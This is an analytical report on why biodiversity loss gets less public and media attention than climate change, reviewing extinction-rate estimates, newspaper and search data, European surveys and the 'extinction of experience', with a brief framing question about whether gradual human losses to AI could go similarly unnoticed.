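# Why biodiversity loss is less salient than climate change, and whether human losses to AI may go unnoticed for the same reasons

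## What are biodiversity loss and public salience?

Biodiversity loss is the decline in the variety of life on Earth as species go extinct, populations shrink and ecosystems degrade. In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a body of more than 130 governments whose role resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, estimated that about one million animal and plant species face extinction. In the foreword to *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019), the IPBES chair and executive secretary hoped that biodiversity would gain "similar priority to that accorded to climate change". Dunne (2022) reported in *Why does nature loss receive less international attention than climate change?* that UN biodiversity summits drew fewer world leaders and less media attention than climate summits.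 One expert told her that negotiators at biodiversity talks discuss funds in millions rather than billions.

Explaining that difference takes some care with terms, because biodiversity loss covers several kinds of damage and people easily confuse attention with concern.

### Genes, species and ecosystems

The usual definition of biodiversity has three levels. IPBES's *Nature’s Dangerous Decline ‘Unprecedented’; Species Extinction Rates ‘Accelerating’*, the press release for the 2019 assessment, refers to diversity "within species, between species and of ecosystems". Diversity within a species consists of inherited genetic differences between individuals, populations and breeds. It can fall while the species thrives. Cattle and sheep are not in danger of extinction, for example, but 559 of the 6,190 breeds of domesticated mammals used for food and farming had died out by 2016, and at least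 1,000 more were at risk (UN News, 2019). Diversity between species is the number and range of different kinds of organism. Ecosystem diversity is the range of living communities and their physical settings, such as reefs, forests and rivers.

A species is extinct once its last member has died, according to the definition quoted in *The epistemological implications of species extinction*. The marl, an Australian bandicoot, is one example. Its first assessment for the Red List, the international register of extinction risk, came only recently and classified it as Extinct, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

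Population decline is a fall in a species' numbers without extinction. Commercial whalers had reduced the sei whale to around 15,000 mature animals by the mid-1970s. The number has since risen to about 45,000, but the population may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*.

Ecosystem degradation is harder to measure with a single count because most of the species involved may survive somewhere. Clearing forest for farming and construction has left the black-and-gold howler, a South American monkey, in small, isolated patches, according to TSN's *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*, a Ukrainian news report. The monkeys are still there, but their numbers are falling and the forest no longer connects their populations.

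Extinction attracts most of the attention, and *Circling the drain*, an article on the extinction crisis, treats this as a mistake. It argues that a short list of extinct species makes biodiversity loss look slow while local populations vanish in great numbers. A frog that has disappeared from nine valleys out of ten still counts as one surviving species. Abundance figures capture some of the losses missing from the list. IPBES estimated that the average abundance of native species has fallen by 20 per cent or more in most major land habitats, mostly since 1900. The Living Planet Index also measures changes in abundance, using monitored populations of vertebrates.

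### Where the one million comes from

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List, has assessed only a small part of life on Earth. Its latest totals, as given by TSN, are 180,090 species assessed and 50,633 threatened with extinction. In October 2025 the totals were 172,620 and 48,646, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). The rise of roughly 2,000 threatened species is weak evidence of how fast nature is declining, because assessors added more than 7,000 species to the list over the same period, and about a quarter of any large batch tends to qualify as threatened.

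*A million threatened species?*, by Andy Purvis of the Natural History Museum in London, who worked on the estimate, explains how IPBES got from tens of thousands to a million. The calculation starts from a published estimate of 8.1 million animal and plant species, of which taxonomists have named around 1.7 million. IPBES took 5.5 million of the 8.1 million to be insects and 2.6 million to be everything else. Across the groups that IUCN has assessed, an average of about 25 per cent of species are threatened. The data for insects are sparse and suggest a lower share, so IPBES used 10 per cent. That gives 550,000 threatened insect species and 650,000 others (Purvis's text has 625,000, apparently a slip), or about 1.2 million in total. IPBES rounded this to one million because the inputs did not justify more precision.

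The figure of 8.1 million species is itself an inference. In groups where biologists have found nearly all the species, the ratios between levels of classification, such as the number of species per genus, are regular. Purvis explains in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'* that researchers checked these ratios on well-described groups, then used them to predict how many species a complete catalogue would hold. Other methods give anything from 3 million to over 100 million, and most of the more careful recent estimates lie between 5 and 20 million. This is the largest source of uncertainty in the headline figure. With the same proportion of insects and the same shares at risk, 5 million species would imply about 740,000 threatened ones, and 20 million would imply about 3 million. Raising the share of insects at risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the top of Purvis's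 range, adds only 275,000.

Critics objected that most of the million are species nobody has described. Purvis replies that leaving them out would mean assuming that none is in danger, and that undescribed species probably face more risk than named ones because they tend to live in small areas. This is a good argument for counting them, but the 25 per cent average is still based on few groups. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives a threatened share only for the few groups in which assessors have covered more than 80 per cent of the species. The shares also vary widely between groups. TSN lists 11 per cent for birds, 26 per cent for mammals, 41 per cent for amphibians and 71 per cent for cycads, a group of palm-like plants.

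"Threatened" also has a technical meaning. It covers species that the Red List classes as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. According to Purvis, a species in the least severe category, Vulnerable, has at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century. At that rate, half of all Vulnerable species would be extinct in about 600 years. The million threatened species will probably disappear if the pressures on them continue, but conservation can still save many of them.

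### How fast species are disappearing

Researchers measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. At 1 E/MSY, a group of 10,000 species loses one species per century. Estimates of the background rate, the normal pace of extinction without human influence, come mainly from fossils and are imprecise. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* cites 0.1 to 1 E/MSY for marine invertebrates, while *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* lists fossil estimates of up to 1.8 E/MSY for mammals.

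Birds and mammals have the best records for estimating the present extinction rate. According to Purvis, about 1.5 per cent of their species have gone extinct since 1500, or 30 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). That is between about 17 and 300 times the background rate, which is estimated at 0.1 to 1.8 E/MSY. This is consistent with the IPBES statement, quoted by UN News, that the rate is "at least tens to hundreds of times higher" than the average of the past 10 million years.

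A count of vertebrates since 1900 gives a similar answer. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* assumes a fairly high background rate of 2 E/MSY, at which nine of 29,400 vertebrate species should go extinct between 1900 and 2050. About 543 had already disappeared when the paper came out, roughly sixty times the expected loss for the whole period. But the multiple depends heavily on what one counts. *Circling the drain* reports 338 vertebrate species formally recorded as extinct since 1500, which on the same assumptions is only about ten times the background rate.

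Estimates for the rest of life vary much more. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* reports current rates for land species from 0.1 to 100 E/MSY, and one calculation of 150 to 260, which would mean 150,000 to 260,000 extinctions in five centuries among two million known species. Some researchers think that calculation is too high. The Red List included 951 extinct species in July 2026, 83 of which survive only outside the wild, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026). Most of the gap between 951 and 150,000 reflects a lack of surveys. To list a species as extinct, surveyors must search its whole range and fail to find it, and they seldom do this for a snail or a beetle. Extinction is also hard to confirm in plants because, as *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* mentions, a species with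 no living plants may survive as dormant seed.

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, dispute that extinction is speeding up. They looked for genera lost over the past 500 years across all kinds of organisms, not just land vertebrates. They found 102, most of them mammals and birds, and almost none among the thousands of genera of fishes, reptiles and amphibians. This is a good reason not to generalize from birds and mammals to everything else. The evidence for a slowdown is weaker, because extinctions are often confirmed decades after they happen, so recent totals are too low. Conservation has also reduced the number of extinctions. Purvis counts 16 bird extinctions that conservationists prevented from 1994 to 2004, compared with 10 confirmed or probable ones.

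Whether these losses amount to a "sixth mass extinction" depends partly on how the term is defined, and *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* points out that palaeontologists have no agreed definition of a mass extinction. Most specialists agree that land species are now going extinct at well above the background rate, but nobody knows how far above it outside a few well-studied groups.

### Salience and concern

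An issue is highly salient when it comes readily to mind and draws news coverage, online searches and politicians' time. Concern is how serious people say the issue is when asked. Knowledge is what they correctly understand about it, and willingness to act is what they would pay, vote for or give up to address it. These are often correlated, but not always. For example, a person may know that amphibians are declining and consider it serious, yet go a year without thinking about it.

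Suppose a pollster asks a town's residents to name the most important problem it faces. Most mention rents or crime, and 2% mention the ageing water mains. When the pollster then asks how serious a problem the mains are, 80% of residents answer "very serious". Concern about the mains is high, but their salience is low because few people think of them unprompted. If a main then bursts and floods the high street, the 2% may become 30% within days, although the other pipes are no worse than before. Similarly, large majorities can call the loss of species serious in a survey while the public pays it almost no attention.

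A species can also become famous without people noticing its decline. The desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa became popular on social media after a video of its odd call went viral. In July 2026 IUCN moved the frog from Near Threatened to Vulnerable, mainly because of diamond mining and new energy infrastructure. According to ABC Color, IUCN also said that the frog's popularity had increased demand for it in the pet trade. A count of searches for the frog's name would show plenty of interest in the frog but would not measure interest in biodiversity loss.

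### The climate comparison

Many of the reasons people give for the neglect of biodiversity loss also apply to climate change. To explain why biodiversity loss gets less attention, a reason must apply more strongly to it than to climate change. This report calls that test the climate comparison.

An explanation for why biodiversity loss gets less public attention than climate change must identify a difference between the two. To take an invented example, long and technical scientific reports can't explain the gap, because both problems have them. IPBES records that about 150 experts analysed more than 15,000 publications for its 2019 assessment, and few people outside government and research will have read the result. But the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are also long and technical. Such reports may still help to explain why both problems get less notice than scientists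 would like. If climate scientists turned out to give journalists better summaries, the summaries would explain the gap, rather than the length of the reports.

Passing the test shows only that a factor could account for the gap if it affected attention, not that it does affect attention. A trait that both problems share can also matter indirectly. Both are gradual, for instance, but if heatwaves make warming noticeable and nothing does the same for species loss, the heatwaves are the difference to examine. The two problems also overlap, which complicates any count of coverage. Climate change has reduced the food of the Antarctic fur seal and so halved its population since 2000, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). A news report on the seals belongs to both subjects, so anyone counting coverage has to decide how to classify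 it.

Several possible explanations can be tested. *Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience* (Soga and Gaston, 2026) defines the extinction of experience as the progressive loss of direct human interactions with nature, which may leave people with too little contact with wildlife to notice its decline. Under shifting baseline syndrome, people judge change against the conditions they first knew, so each generation takes a poorer state of nature as normal. Biodiversity may lack a headline metric, one widely recognised number that represents the whole problem as global temperature rise does for climate change. Species may disappear without a felt event, a dated occurrence that people experience or watch and attribute to the underlying trend. Fragmented responsibility may weaken alarm by spreading causes and duties over so many actors that none is clearly responsible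 for the whole. The rival explanations are that climate change may have reached the public agenda first and taken up the limited room there, or that people may simply judge that less is at stake when species vanish.

AI may also gradually replace human roles, skills and institutions, through many small substitutions that each seem too minor to report. The second question is which of the reasons people overlook the loss of wild species would also lead them to overlook these human losses.

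## How much less attention does biodiversity loss get than climate change?

Much of the discussion of this gap goes back to one count of newspaper articles. Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues (2018) searched twelve major newspapers for the years 1991 to 2016 and found up to eight times as many articles about climate change as about biodiversity. The title of their paper, *Our House Is Burning*, comes from a speech at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, in which the French president Jacques Chirac said, referring to both problems, that "our house is burning down and we're blind to it". *Our House Is Burning* argues that people have since begun to notice climate change but are still blind to biodiversity loss.

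### Twelve newspapers, 1991 to 2016

Four of the newspapers were American, four Canadian and four British, among them The New York Times, The Globe and Mail and The Guardian. Legagneux and colleagues counted an article as climate coverage if it contained "climate change", "global warming" or "IPCC" (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change). Their search terms for biodiversity were "biodiversity", "endangered species", "IPBES" and "ecosystem services", meaning the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination and clean water.

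Before 2000, newspapers gave biodiversity and climate change about the same amount of coverage. Climate change then pulled ahead, and the gap kept growing from 2003. Over the whole period, newspapers ran 3.3 times as many articles on climate change as on biodiversity. That average understates the later gap because it includes the years of near-equal coverage; by 2016, they ran up to eight times as many. The trend was similar in all three countries, so the politics of one country or the tastes of a few editors probably did not produce it.

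The study also counted research papers worldwide and public research grants in the United States and Canada, to check whether newspapers wrote more about climate change because scientists did. It concludes that scientific output does not explain the difference in coverage, although climate research grew faster than biodiversity research. After 2006, the number of climate papers rose by about 1,725 a year, compared with 672 for biodiversity, and climate funding rose by $107 million a year, compared with $45 million. The timing supports the study's conclusion, because coverage diverged around 2000 and the growth of climate papers only sped up in 2006. Biodiversity coverage also showed no relation to biodiversity research (the correlations were below 0.07), while climate coverage rose with climate research (above 0.55). Faster growth in climate science may still have helped widen the gap after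 2006.

The researchers then looked at what made coverage rise. They listed 66 monthly events, such as UN conferences, and used a statistical procedure to find the peaks in each series of articles. Fourteen of the 17 climate peaks fell in a month with a listed event, but only five of the 15 biodiversity peaks did. For every match, they read the titles and abstracts to confirm that the articles mentioned the event. Listed events occupied at most 66 of the 312 months, so about three of the 15 biodiversity peaks could have matched by chance.

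This is good evidence that climate coverage follows a calendar of known events. It is weaker evidence about biodiversity, because the result depends on which events the study listed. Ten peaks in biodiversity coverage matched no listed event, but an unlisted one may have led editors to run more stories in those months.

### What a keyword search misses

A newspaper story about starving puffins or the felling of an old forest may not use any of the four biodiversity terms, such as "biodiversity" or "ecosystem services". It is harder to write a climate story without the words "climate change" or "global warming". The search therefore probably missed a larger share of the biodiversity coverage, and the real ratio in 2016 was probably lower than eight to one.

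Legagneux and colleagues knew about this problem and tried a second set of terms, including "species extinction", "mass extinction" and "invasive species". They report similar results but did not publish the figures. Most of these terms are also specialist phrases, so the check does little to pick up articles about puffins. They left out "nature" and "environment" because both words appear in articles on many subjects. Anthropocene Magazine (2018) pointed out that searching for these words might well find more coverage, and that the team had not looked at social media or online-only news.

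The paper's count clearly missed some press coverage. When IPBES published its assessment of pollinators, the press gave a lot of attention to the loss of bees and its consequences for people, but the count shows no particular rise, even though "IPBES" was one of the search terms. The paper describes this as a possible limit of its method, and also as a sign that the public has trouble with the concept of biodiversity.

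Another choice inflated the ratio. The authors removed every article that both searches found, so that no article mixed the two subjects. If newspapers run 800 articles on climate change and 200 on biodiversity, with 100 articles counted in both groups, the ratio is four to one. Without the shared articles, it becomes 700 to 100, or seven to one. The size of this effect depends on the overlap, which probably grew as climate change became a threat to more species. A story like that of the Antarctic fur seals would have been excluded if it used terms from both lists.

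Searching for animals by name would catch the puffins, but it would also introduce errors. In *Automating the analysis of public saliency and attitudes toward biodiversity*, Giebink, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started from the 5,650 mammal species on the Red List, which have 9,150 English common names. Reporters rarely use the formal names. They write "bat" rather than "intermediate horseshoe bat", and a search for everyday names also finds articles about sports teams, companies and people such as Tiger Woods. In news from 2019 to 2021, up to 62 per cent of the articles that contained bat terms were unrelated to bats as wildlife.

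Giebink and colleagues used a language model to sort articles by the topic of their titles and discard the irrelevant ones. They then checked 1,000 articles by hand. On average, about 84 per cent of the articles the filter kept were relevant, and it kept about 88 per cent of the relevant ones. For one animal name, however, only 26 per cent of the kept articles were relevant. The test covered ten groups of mammals. A fair comparison with climate change would need the same work for birds, fish, insects and plants, and a way to pick out stories about decline. Animals can also get attention for other reasons, as the desert rain frog did. News about horseshoe bats jumped in January 2020 because of their suspected link to Covid-19.

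### Coverage and searches since 2016

The ratio of eight to one is now ten years old, and climate coverage has fallen since its peak in 2021. *Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest* (2026) reports figures from the Media and Climate Change Observatory, which tracks climate news around the world. Coverage fell by 14 per cent from 2024 to 2025, leaving it 38 per cent below the peak. If biodiversity coverage held steady while climate coverage fell by 38 per cent, a ratio of eight to one would shrink to about five to one. But other environmental news may well have fallen too, in which case the ratio would hardly have changed.

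Schleiffer (2025) writes that news outlets still give biodiversity little attention compared with climate change or popular culture, citing Mammides and Campos-Arceiz (2025) and the count by Legagneux and colleagues. Schleiffer adds that public interest is rising on social media and in Google searches, but that the amount of reporting has not kept up.

In May 2019, IPBES announced that a million species were at risk, just after Meghan Markle, the Duchess of Sussex, had given birth. According to DW's *Urgent biodiversity loss warnings fall flat* (2019), news of the birth kept the report off the front pages of all but two of Britain's national newspapers. Google searches for Prince Harry were 14 times as high as those for biodiversity that day, and searches for Markle were 31 times as high. The episode shows that biodiversity loss has low salience, but not that it gets less attention than climate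 change, since a royal birth would probably have overshadowed a climate report as well.

The UN climate and biodiversity treaties each have regular conferences of the parties, or COPs, which allow a more direct test. In 2022 the two summits were held within a few weeks of each other. *We need to talk about COP15* (2022), from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, compared how often Twitter users mentioned them from January to 17 November. Users mentioned #COP27, the climate summit, more than 21 times as often as #COP15, the biodiversity summit.

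That ratio has two faults that work in opposite directions. The count stopped in the last days of the climate summit, about three weeks before the biodiversity summit opened, so it exaggerates the gap by including posts made during the first summit but none made during the second. But it also includes posts about a UN desertification summit in Ivory Coast, which used the same #COP15 tag and whose talks coincided with one of the three spikes in the data. Without those posts, the gap would be larger. The early cut-off probably matters more, because people post most about a summit while it is going on.

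The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Only about six times as many people saw the posts about the climate summit as saw those about COP15, but the climate summit had about 110 times as many impressions, which IDS calculated by adding up the followers of the accounts that posted. IDS infers from the small difference in reach that COP15 had fewer but more prominent supporters. But the impressions imply that the average #COP27 post came from an account with about five times as many followers, which suggests that the climate summit had the more prominent supporters. Because the estimates range from six to 110 times, the Twitter data show little more than that the climate summit got much more attention in that period.

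The 2024 biodiversity summit in Cali, Colombia, was the largest in the history of the biodiversity treaty, with 23,000 registered participants and "unprecedented media attention" (Zelli, 2025, *Groundhog Day at the 2024 United Nations biodiversity conference*). That comparison is with earlier biodiversity summits, so the gap with climate change may have narrowed that year but remained large.

The next summit opened in Yerevan, Armenia, on 19 October 2026 with more than 10,000 delegates, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* (2026). That is less than half the number registered for Cali, although not everyone who registers attends. Major international newsrooms covered the result. Dir.bg's *COP17*, a Bulgarian press round-up, quotes reports by the Financial Times, the BBC, The New York Times, Le Monde, The Guardian and others on a deal that promised more effort but too little money.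 Comparing this coverage with that of a climate summit would require knowing how many articles the outlets ran and where they placed them.

Search engines record what people look for on their own initiative, which makes them a more direct measure of salience than the news. In *Public interest in biodiversity and climate change*, Tong, Lenda and colleagues (2026) studied searches from 2011 to late 2022 on Google in the United Kingdom and on Baidu, the dominant Chinese search engine, in China. British searches had five marked peaks for biodiversity and four for climate change, while Chinese searches had six and five. Both companies publish relative search volumes, which show when interest in a subject rose, and the study does not give the number of searches behind each peak. The similar peak counts therefore do not mean that the two subjects were equally popular.

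Tong and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked news articles from the time of each peak and labelled every sentence in their opening few hundred words by topic. In Britain, the news around climate peaks often covered protest (131 labels, 111 of them for the campaign group Extinction Rebellion) and celebrities and opinion leaders (91 labels, 62 of them for the activist Greta Thunberg). Neither category appears in the biodiversity results, despite Extinction Rebellion's name. The leading topics there were international negotiations, threats to species and the benefits of nature.

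In China, official occasions played a large part in the search peaks for both subjects. Peaks in biodiversity searches coincided with the International Day for Biological Diversity and the UN summit that China hosted in Kunming. Peaks in climate searches coincided with news about the country's environmental leadership and the Beijing Winter Olympics. The contrast between climate peaks linked to activists and biodiversity peaks linked to diplomats may therefore be specific to Britain. The method is also limited because ten articles picked by a search engine's ranking can show what was in the news when people searched, but not why they searched.

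### Concern in European surveys

Biodiversity loss gets little coverage even though most people in the EU say protecting nature is essential. The main evidence comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion polls. In February and March 2026, interviewers questioned about 26,500 people in all 27 EU countries about biodiversity. *Eurobarometer shows continued public support for biodiversity protection across Europe* (CDE Almería, 2026), a notice from a European documentation centre in Spain, reports that more than 90 per cent regarded protecting biodiversity and nature as essential for health, food security and clean water. *Biodiversity, more than 9 out of 10 Europeans push for protection* (Casadei, 2026) reports that 96 per cent agreed that people have a responsibility to look after nature.

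The corresponding 2025 survey on climate change found that 85 per cent of Europeans considered it a major problem and 81 per cent supported the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050, according to *Climate change*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT).

The higher figure for biodiversity, 90 against 85 for climate change, doesn't show that Europeans worry more about biodiversity. The climate question was about a problem, while the biodiversity questions were mostly about the value of something good. A person can agree that healthy nature is essential for clean water and still believe that nature is doing fine. Such statements also attract agreement because few people would tell an interviewer, for example, that humans have no responsibility for nature.

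A stricter question can give a much lower figure. *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* (Eylering, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) cites a Norwegian survey in which only half of respondents considered biodiversity loss both real and a major environmental problem. Norway is not in the EU, so the difference from the Eurobarometer can't all be attributed to wording, but the Norwegian survey at least asked about the loss itself.

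The Eurobarometer results show that concern for nature is widespread in Europe, but they can't show whether people are more concerned about nature or the climate. When nearly everyone expresses both concerns, a survey needs to make people choose between them, for example by asking for the most serious problem on a list that includes climate change and species loss.

### The word "biodiversity"

Part of the gap may come from vocabulary. "Biodiversity" is a scientific coinage that many people still don't understand, whereas "climate change" is made up of two ordinary words. In Eurobarometer's *Attitudes about biodiversity loss* (2007), 35 per cent of EU citizens said they knew what "biodiversity" meant. In Eurobarometer's *Attitudes towards biodiversity, wave 2* (2010), 38 per cent said they knew, and another 28 per cent had heard the word but didn't know its meaning. In 2018 about two in five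 said they understood it and 71 per cent had at least heard of it, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Poll shows that consciousness about biodiversity is up*. Casadei reported that the share who said they knew what biodiversity is had reached 55 per cent by 2026.

Some of that rise may come from a change of method, because the 2007 survey relied mainly on landline telephones and the 2026 survey used face-to-face interviews. All four figures are also self-reported. When researchers in Lisbon asked people to explain the word, many were unfamiliar with it and only about 20 per cent described it as the diversity of animals or plants, according to Eylering and colleagues.

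In 2026, about 45 per cent of Europeans did not claim to know what biodiversity is, yet more than 90 per cent called protecting "biodiversity and nature" essential. Much of this concern is probably for nature in general, since people can have an opinion about nature without knowing what biodiversity is. They may not feel the same about genetic diversity or the number of beetle species.

In September 2021, Eylering and colleagues gave members of a German online panel one minute to type whatever words occurred to them in response to a prompt. 131 people responded to "biodiversity" and 130 different people to "biodiversity loss". The researchers used the plain German phrase *biologische Vielfalt* (biological diversity) instead of *Biodiversität* because they expected people to find it easier.

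For biodiversity, the most common answers were "animal", "plant" and "nature". For biodiversity loss, "species loss" came first with 38 mentions and "climate change" second with 16, ahead of "plant", "insect" and "bee". The top two appeared together in the same person's answers 11 times. In the researchers' network of the more frequent answers, "climate change" was linked to as many other words as "species loss" was.

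This suggests that some people see the two problems as one, or see species loss as part of climate change. If so, some of the attention that researchers count as going to climate also goes to species loss, and the gap is smaller than the counts imply. The evidence is thin, because sixteen mentions among 130 people is only about one person in eight. The researchers also did not ask what "climate change" brought to mind. If few people would have answered "species loss", then climate news does little to remind the public of biodiversity, even if a question about biodiversity reminds them of the climate.

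The history of the gap is a better argument against blaming it on the word "biodiversity". In the 1990s the word was newer and no easier to understand than it is today, yet the twelve newspapers gave biodiversity about as much space as climate change. The gap widened between 2007 and 2016, while the share of Europeans who said they knew the word slowly grew. The word's obscurity may well reduce coverage, and it certainly makes coverage harder to count, but it cannot explain why coverage of the two subjects diverged around 2000.

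### How well researchers have measured the gap

The most reliable evidence is the gap in newspaper coverage between 2000 and 2016. The gap appeared in three countries and with two sets of search terms, so climate change almost certainly got more coverage than biodiversity loss. The size of the gap is less certain. Eight to one is probably a high estimate for the English-language press, because the missed stories and the discarded overlap both raise the ratio. Later figures also show a gap but do not give a dependable ratio for the 2020s. Pollsters have mostly not measured whether people are less concerned about species than about the climate, because they asked different questions about each.

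The two problems started with equal attention, and species loss was as gradual, scattered and hard to see in 1995 as in 2016. Those features can explain the later gap only if something happened around the turn of the century that made them matter, or that gave climate change a new advantage.

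## Does losing everyday contact with nature hide species decline?

People may overlook the decline of wild species because they rarely encounter them. Many ecologists think this loss of everyday contact, called the "extinction of experience", leads people to know less about nature, care less about it and protect less of it. This could help explain why biodiversity loss fell behind climate change in the news, provided that contact has fallen and that people need it more to notice species disappearing than to notice the climate changing.

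### Robert Pyle's vacant lots

The American biologist and writer Robert Pyle coined the term in the magazine *Horticulture* in 1978. *The importance of the exposome and allostatic load* (Logan, Prescott and colleagues, 2018) quotes the article, in which Pyle asked what the extinction of the condor could mean to a child "who has never seen a wren". He returned to the idea in *The Thunder Tree*, his 1993 memoir about his childhood near the suburbs of Denver, Colorado.

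Pyle (2003), in *Nature matrix*, was mainly worried about common species dying out within a person's "radius of reach", the area that person can get to in daily life. The radius is smaller for the poor, the disabled, the very old and the very young. A butterfly that disappears from a city's last patches of waste ground may be common twenty miles away and won't be on any list of extinct species, but a seven-year-old in that city will never see one. According to Pyle, people get used to such absences and their neighbourhood becomes duller. They recognise fewer species, care less about them and do less to protect the rest, so more disappear. He thought the same could happen when a neighbourhood loses cultural or architectural variety.

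On this view, a vacant lot can be worth more to a child than a nature reserve, where fences and fixed paths prevent digging, prowling and catching things. Pyle once watched boys skip quarters across an ornamental pool in a shopping mall. They told him they had no place outdoors to skip stones.

Pyle also tried to measure the effect. His index takes the percentage of butterfly species that a city has lost, divides it by the city's area and by the number of years, and multiplies the result by 1,000. Aurora, a fast-growing town on the edge of Denver, scored about ten thousand times higher than Staten Island, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Part of that difference comes from dividing by area. If two cities lose the same percentage of their butterfly species in the same period, the one with a tenth of the area scores ten times higher. The index also contains no information about people. Pyle thought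 it reasonable to conclude that fewer children in Aurora would become naturalists, but he had no data on them and suggested that researchers compare the index with surveys of attitudes.

### The steps of the cycle

Soga and Gaston (2016), in *Extinction of experience*, divided Pyle's account into links that researchers can test separately. They give two main reasons why contact with nature falls. One is a loss of opportunity, as people move to cities or as plants and animals disappear from where they live. The other is a loss of orientation, or inclination to seek nature out. Television, computer games and tightly scheduled childhoods compete for time children once spent outdoors, and people who had little contact with nature as children are less inclined to look for it as adults.

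A new park gives people more chances to spend time in nature but may not make them want to. In Brisbane, researchers found that people's emotional connection to nature was a better predictor of how often they used green space than the amount of green space in their neighbourhood. A city could therefore plant more trees even as its residents spend less time around them.

In the next step, less contact harms people's health and weakens their attachment to nature, their attitudes and finally their behaviour. Soga and Gaston support this with surveys from several countries. In Hong Kong, residents who visited local green spaces more often were willing to pay more to recover lost green spaces. Americans who hiked, fished or watched birds in forests gave more money to conservation and were more likely to vote for candidates committed to environmental protection.

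In the last step of the cycle, a public that cares less about nature protects less of it, which leaves less for people to encounter. This step has the least support. Soga and Gaston (2026) acknowledge in *Reconnecting People to Nature Across Society to Shape the Future of Biodiversity* that whether people's attitudes affect wildlife may depend on political and economic conditions. Some cities have also gained green space in recent decades, so the decline that Pyle called inexorable can at least slow. Pyle also doubted that enthusiasm was enough. When he saw butterfly watchers arrive in large cars that used a lot of fuel, he questioned how well they understood what they had come to see.

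### From parents to children

In May 2026, Soga and Gaston proposed two ways the cycle could pass from one generation to the next. In the first, parents who have had little contact with nature pass that lack of contact on to their children. They may choose a home with little greenery nearby, keep a garden with few plants for wildlife, or feel uneasy in woods and discourage their children from playing there. In the second, the parents know nature well but can't give their children the same experience. A woman who spent her childhood catching newts may raise her own children in a district without ponds, or among neighbours who think it unsafe for children to play outside.

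There is good evidence that parents affect how much wildlife their children encounter, partly by deciding how far from home they can go. Many people also settle near where they grew up or in a similar kind of neighbourhood, so their children grow up in surroundings like their own. Children can influence parents too. A programme that taught Girl Scouts to save energy also changed their parents' habits, but saving energy is very different from learning to recognise birds, so the same may not happen with knowledge of wildlife.

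The more speculative part of the proposal concerns genes. Parents who enjoy nature may pass on genes that incline their children to enjoy it and also provide a garden full of insects, and a child who shows an interest in animals may get more encouragement. Soga and Gaston know of no study that directly measures how genes and surroundings combine here, and they present the framework as a guide for research. It also raises a problem for older studies of childhood, because if keen parents provide both the genes and the access to nature, adult nature lovers will tend to report outdoor childhoods even if the time outdoors had little to do with their later interest.

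Whether each generation also comes to accept its poorer surroundings as normal is a separate question about memory.

### Is contact falling?

*A global synthesis of trends in human experience of nature* (Cazalis, Loreau and Barragan-Jason, 2022) found little evidence on whether people's contact with nature is declining, though many researchers treat the decline as established. Its review of 1,457 papers found only 18 studies that measured a trend over time. Eleven of these measured direct contact, such as visits to parks or sightings of animals. The other seven measured how much nature appears in books, films and other cultural products.

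Studies have found that direct contact with nature declined in some places but not in others. Visits to national parks in the United States fell by a quarter over 24 years, and Americans also did less camping, hiking, hunting and fishing. In Japan, people reported seeing fewer kinds of plants and animals, especially as children. But a study of 280 protected areas worldwide found rising visits in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and a survey in Singapore found no significant change in the use of green space.

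A survey covering 120 years of childhoods in Germany and the Czech Republic included questions about individual species and activities. Nine of the 31 measures fell, 16 rose and six showed no clear trend. Fewer children saw skylarks, more saw hedgehogs, and there was no clear change for cuckoos.

Cazalis and colleagues pooled the studies that gave enough data and estimated a negative but not statistically significant trend in direct contact. In the studies that compared two dates, the average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, with a P value of 0.69. If contact had not changed, studies of this size would produce a difference at least that large about 69 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with a substantial fall, no change or a rise, so it is not good evidence that contact has fallen or that it has held steady.

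Many of the studies also measured something other than the everyday contact Pyle had in mind. A family that stops visiting Yellowstone can still see sparrows at home. According to Logan and colleagues, the best evidence on everyday contact comes from Japan, where researchers found that younger people had encountered fewer of 21 common flowering plants in childhood than older people had. But older people had to think back further, and nostalgia may explain some of the difference.

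The evidence that nature appears less in culture is better than the evidence that people have less direct contact with it. Nature-related words have become rarer in English-language fiction, song lyrics and film storylines since 1950. American children's books published between 1938 and 2008 showed fewer animals and natural settings over time, and Disney and Pixar films contained fewer animal species. The pooled trend was negative (P = 0.0007). But these studies counted what writers and film studios produced, and a child who sees few animals in picture books may watch hours of wildlife videos.

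Because there were so few direct measurements, Cazalis and colleagues also examined where people live. The share of the world's population living in urban areas rose from 33.6 to 55.7 per cent over about 60 years. The average distance from people's homes to the nearest land with low human impact grew by 7 per cent between 2000 and 2020, to 9.73 km. Victor Cazalis told Popular Science (*Why it matters that humans and nature are growing apart*) that even this small rise matters because it took only twenty years and would be hard to reverse.

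The press release, idw's *Humans and nature* (2022), was headlined "The distance is growing". That is correct for physical distance, but readers could easily think the study had confirmed a worldwide loss of contact with nature, when it found insufficient evidence for one. Distance doesn't measure contact, since someone who lives 10 km from undeveloped land can see foxes every night. The distance also shrank in parts of Europe and North America, the continents where climate change pulled ahead in the newspaper count.

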